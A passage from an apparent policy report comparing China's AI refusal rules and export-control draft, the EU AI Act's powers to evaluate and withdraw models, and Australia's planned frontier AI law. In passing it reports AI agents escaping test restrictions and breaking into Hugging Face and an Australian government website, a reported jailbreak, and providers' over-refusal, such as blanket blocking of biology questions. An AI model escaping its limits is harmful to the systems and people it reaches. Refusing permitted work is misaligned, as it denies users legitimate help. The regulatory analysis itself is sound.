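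Parts of the 2025 standard reduce such gaps inside China. Question banks now have to cover every language the service supports, which would expose a model that behaves well in Chinese but not in English. A company that downloads the weights and opens its own public chatbot in China becomes a provider and has to add the missing layers. Downloading the weights in Brazil or Germany triggers no comparable requirement.

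The distinction may hardly matter for output that could help an attacker, because neither the filters nor the training has to address it. An attacker who leaves a domestic service whose keyword list covers subversion and discrimination gains little beyond avoiding account suspension and log review.

### The 2026 campaign

On 30 April 2026 the CAC announced an investigation of AI platforms, applications, agents and model providers. It published results from the first phase on 6 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) names Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiyu (better known as MiniMax), and classifies the campaign as content moderation.

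These companies knew the rules well, since each had helped draft the 2024 document or the 2025 standard, directly or through its cloud business. Their inclusion therefore suggests that the requirements are difficult to meet at scale, or that the regulator wanted to make an example of the largest companies. Zhipu had already warned investors of this risk.

The Fangda lawyers describe the CAC's usual approach as "soft". Officials make informal enquiries, invite companies to private talks, inspect their offices and order them to correct breaches, but only occasionally impose penalties. Publishing company names goes a step beyond a private talk. American officials also relied on private calls in June, but Chinese providers can at least check officials' requests against a published text.

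The campaign gives providers a reason to refuse more questions, while the standard limits excessive refusals. A company that has just appeared in the CAC's results has reason to tighten its filters, and wrongly refusing a question about geography is unlikely to cause a scandal. Whether providers keep to the 5% ceiling depends on whether officials ever take action against a company for refusing too much.

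### Limits on foreign access

The domestic rules do not control who uses Chinese models abroad, but officials began to consider such controls in the summer of 2026. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, a Reuters report based on three unnamed people, describes meetings led by the Ministry of Commerce with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies. The talks covered limits on the most advanced models, both closed and more open, including some unreleased ones. Officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. They had not settled the scope of the limits, and two of the sources said these might apply only to future models.

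Trivium China read the talks as an attempt to gain the kind of control Washington was exercising over models like Mythos. If a Chinese company published the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos, attackers anywhere could use it against China, or against other countries that would then blame China. But Chinese models have spread abroad because they are cheap and good enough for many ordinary jobs, and cutting off new releases could destroy that advantage.

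The outcome so far is a draft, in which the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed on 16 October to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

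This draft covers hacking, which the refusal standard omits. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, lists among the proposed bans technology for generating malicious code that can evade detection and attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI tools that help find vulnerabilities would need a licence rather than be banned, because defenders use them too. The ministries make roughly the same distinction as Anthropic between writing attack code and looking for flaws, but they apply it to technology exports rather than to the answers users receive.

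Models above certain sizes would also need a licence. The Straits Times reports that this applies to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy, if they reach 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) or rank in the world's top ten. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, which works through the draft's entries, treats the training data as a separate trigger. On its reading, a model's core technology is covered if the model reaches 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 calculations to train, or ranks among the world leaders. This more detailed reading would cover more models, because a large model would need a licence whatever data it was trained on.

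The effect on foreign users depends on the exemptions. The draft does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release, and the government promises automatic licences for some other open-source exports. According to the Beijing lawyers, the ministry also proposes to exclude model services. A customer in Paris would then probably need no licence to send prompts to a model running in China, whereas the American order in June stopped that kind of use. Installing the model in a data centre abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own foreign servers might get an automatic licence.

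These exemptions do not address most of Trivium's security concern, because the draft is most lenient towards open release, and a model whose weights anyone can download would help attackers most. The Ministry of Commerce justifies the controls by the risk that non-state actors could misuse the technology against critical infrastructure. To address that risk, it would have to withhold automatic approval from a dangerous open model before its developer publishes it.

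Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 3 December. One part is already in force, and since 16 October anyone who exports a listed technology has had to register first with the Ministry of Commerce. The duty covers selling the technology, licensing model weights for use abroad and passing control of the technology to a foreign owner, even if the parties began the deal before that date. The government learns from registration where the technology is going, but registration does not by itself stop the export. Akin warns that the range of technologies and activities companies must register is still unsettled.

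## Powers set in statute: the European Union and Australia's proposal

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to take an AI model off the European market. This power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that sets out duties and penalties in advance. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate too, but it has not settled most of the details.

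### What the AI Act asks of developers

The Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. Every provider of such a model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also document the model and inform the companies that build on it, except in the case of some open-source models without "systemic risk". Systemic risk is roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure against cyber and physical threats.

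Under the Act, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the figure in China's draft export controls. Such a model isn't exempt from the Act's duties if it has an open licence, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. Models on sale before August 2025 have a transition period, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 don't qualify because both came out in 2026.

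### What the code of practice adds

Independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show compliance in other ways. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, but Meta did not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

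According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), an appendix to the code names four risks that need particular attention: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the code, sets out what a signatory does before release:

1. It identifies the systemic risks of the model.
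2. It analyses each one.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that it has written and justified itself.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts the assessment again.

Before putting the model on the market, the signatory also sends a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report is not an application for permission.

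The code's wording on safeguards is broad. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes the main measure, under which signatories adopt safety mitigations that are "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle". They also protect the model and the hardware it runs on, which matters for cyber misuse because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without its classifiers. When assessing risk, signatories should consider the software around the model as well as the model itself, so a safety classifier counts in a provider's favour.

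Once the model is in service, the signatory monitors it and reports serious incidents. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives deadlines of two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must also describe whether and how governments influence their decisions to release a model. OpenAI's arrangement with US officials over the GPT-5.6 preview seems to belong in that description.

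The Act and the code require companies to manage risk, but they contain no list of forbidden requests and no minimum refusal rate like China's 95%. One provider could block every request for an exploit, while another could let its model write exploits for security testers whose identity it has checked. Both could comply if each showed that the remaining risk was acceptable.

The code also sets no limit on wrongful refusals. Its drafters encouraged methods that reduce a danger while keeping useful abilities, and acknowledged that these take more work than blunter measures. A company that blocked nearly all biology questions, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5, would probably still meet its commitments under the code.

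### From a first request to a withdrawal

The Commission's powers range from asking questions to removing a model from sale. The table lists its powers under each article and what the provider is entitled to.

| Step | What the Commission can do | What the provider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue (optional) | Ask about tests and safeguards | A chance to explain, and to offer commitments |
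| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | The legal basis, the purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do it | The legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline for the access request; a chance to challenge the experts' independence |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | Require compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The procedural rights that companies have under EU product law |
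| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Preliminary findings, at least 21 days to reply, access to the file and court review |

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a provider must answer an information request. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The office can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientific experts.

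The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the detailed rules for evaluations. The Commission can demand the weights, the source code and every level of access the provider's own employees have, so it could probably test a model like Fable 5 both with and without its classifiers. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the tests, which would keep the company from learning what the evaluators tried and adjusting the model accordingly.

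Article 93 of the EU AI Act covers the last step before a fine. The European Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". To restrict, withdraw or recall a model, it need only consider the measure necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the article lets the Commission require a provider to withdraw a model without evaluating it first. A court might read the article more narrowly, since it would be strange for the harsher measure to need less evidence.

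A provider can avoid this by offering commitments during the dialogue. The Commission may make them binding and close the matter. Lutnick's 30 June letter similarly recorded Anthropic's promises and lifted the controls, but by then the model had been off the market for 18 days.

A provider that doesn't comply with a "request" under Article 93 risks a fine under the European Commission's *Article 101*, so such a request resembles the order to Anthropic more than the request to OpenAI. The maximum fine is €15 million for a provider with a turnover below €500 million and €300 million for one with a turnover of €10 billion. The penalty for ignoring a withdrawal request is financial, whereas Lutnick also threatened criminal penalties.

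Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The provider sees the documents the findings mention, with secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full file. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes.

A provider's protection against withdrawal comes partly from another law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the provision that gives model providers the procedural rights in a 2019 EU regulation on product checks. Under that regulation, officials must give a company at least 10 working days to respond before they act, unless urgency makes this impossible. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* states that the Court can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. A provider's ability to challenge an Article 93 request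 directly may depend on whether the Court treats the request as a decision. If the Court does not, the provider would have to refuse the request and then contest the fine.

Before it opens proceedings for a fine, the Commission can also order interim measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. The rules on interim measures set no minimum notice period. This power came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

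### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th. The 24th is more likely, because Mätzler works for a firm that represents model providers in the EU, and the 29th was a Saturday.

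One group of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Arab48 gives the figure of 30 for the safety requests, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer those.

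Mätzler reports that the letters were headed "Simple request for information". For some other AI products, a company can ignore a simple request without penalty, but Article 91 has no such exception for general-purpose models.

On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents, which had broken out of their tests. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen says the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself.

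As of 11 October, the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies and had not established a breach. Its public warnings so far concern models that act on their own, so it has yet to show how it would respond to a jailbreak like the one Amazon reported.

### Whom a withdrawal would bind

The Commission addresses its requests to a model's provider. The definition of a provider, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*, covers anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. A model reaches the market when someone first makes it available in the EU, free or for payment. According to the law firm Freshfields, the ways of doing this include an API, a cloud computing service and a copy on a customer's own machines.

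On this definition, Anthropic is almost certainly the provider of Claude on Amazon Bedrock, because it developed the model and Bedrock customers buy it under Anthropic's brand. AWS would become a provider if it had another company build a model and sold it as Amazon's own. If the Commission required Fable 5 to be withdrawn, Anthropic would therefore have to ask AWS, Google and Microsoft to stop supplying it in Europe. They would probably comply, as AWS did in June, but Article 93 gives the Commission no power to send them the request directly. In China, by contrast, a company that built a public chatbot on Claude would be responsible for it.

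A withdrawal would also be easier to carry out than the US order because it would apply to a market instead of a nationality. A company can tell roughly which customers are in Europe from their billing details and data-centre regions.

A customer that modifies a model usually doesn't become its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold for becoming one at a third of the computing power used to train the original. If training took 6 × 10^25 calculations, a bank would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 modifying the model. If the customer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk. Above the threshold, the customer and the original provider may both have duties, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

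This test suits companies that adapt a model to their own documents, but it is a poor guide to cyber misuse. Someone can train the refusals out of an open-weight model with computing power far below the one-third threshold. The Commission might still argue that the change had increased the systemic risk, since Slaughter and May describe the threshold as indicative.

### Australia's announcement of 10 November

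In June an OpenAI prototype got past its restrictions during training and broke into an Australian government website that held health statistics and private files. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and three ministers announced that they would put mandatory safeguards for frontier AI companies into law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by an Australian law firm, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

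- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond as standards and rules change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. None of the six duties concerns what a model may answer, and the list does not include a power to take a model off the market.

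On the same day, the government published the recommendations of a review of the OpenAI break-in and accepted all 18. One is to consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of cyber incidents that AI agents cause. Another is to explore protections for companies that report incidents and vulnerabilities. A parliamentary committee had gone further in October and recommended limits on how the government could use such reports against the company that made them. The announcement of the new law doesn't mention those limits. Companies would probably report more with that protection, but if it were too broad, a company could avoid punishment by reporting itself early.

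The Australian government has published no draft law or start date. It has not defined a frontier AI company, and Piper Alderman notes that the definition could be based on computing power, ability or revenue. A test based on computing power would be easy to apply but might miss a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking. Ministers also have to decide what counts as a serious risk or a reportable incident, what "rapidly" means, how much access evaluators get, how large the penalties are and whether directors could be personally liable.

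European companies already have similar duties, and the Commission can fine those that break them, so Albanese's description of Australia as "a first mover" is hard to accept. Australia would, however, be among the first to write a law in response to a break-in by an AI agent.

### A slower process and its risks

The American order and the European procedure differ most in what a company learns before it loses access to a market. Australia has not yet decided any of these points.

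| | US order of 12 June | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hours | At least 10 working days to respond before a withdrawal, except in urgent cases; at least 21 days to answer findings before a fine |
| Reasons | No evidence in the letter | Required for access to a model; preliminary findings before a fine |
| Appeal | None offered in the letter that lifted the order; no court has ruled | The Court of Justice can review Commission decisions |
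| Speed | Users lost access the same evening | No model withdrawn so far; interim measures available in emergencies |

A slower process with stated reasons lets a company correct a mistake. In June the main dispute was whether Amazon's technique gave attackers anything they couldn't get from other models. European evaluators with full access to Fable 5 could have tested this while the model stayed on sale, and asked for a better classifier if they found a problem. Published reasons would also help outsiders judge whether officials were treating a company unfairly, which they can't do under the secret American framework.

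The objection is that an attack can happen before the AI Office finishes an evaluation. The first information requests went out about six weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Commission had no enforcement powers for the first three of those weeks, which excuses part of the delay. Soares quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, as calling Europe's response "silence". In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned that the AI Office needed many more technical staff and recommended 100 people for its safety unit.

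Interim measures resolve part of this objection, but the Commission can use them only if it can point to a likely breach of the Act. A company could follow all the rules and still discover a dangerous jailbreak. The Commission would then have to rely on Article 93, which it has never used to withdraw a model, so nobody knows how quickly it would act.

Political pressure could also slow enforcement. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its new powers early, expects the first three to six months of enforcement to shape later enforcement for years.

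For a model that runs on a company's own servers, the slower process is usually better, because the provider can tighten a classifier within days while officials investigate. The emergency power is for cases that can't wait. With an open-weight model, the Commission's best opportunity to act is before release, when it receives the provider's report.
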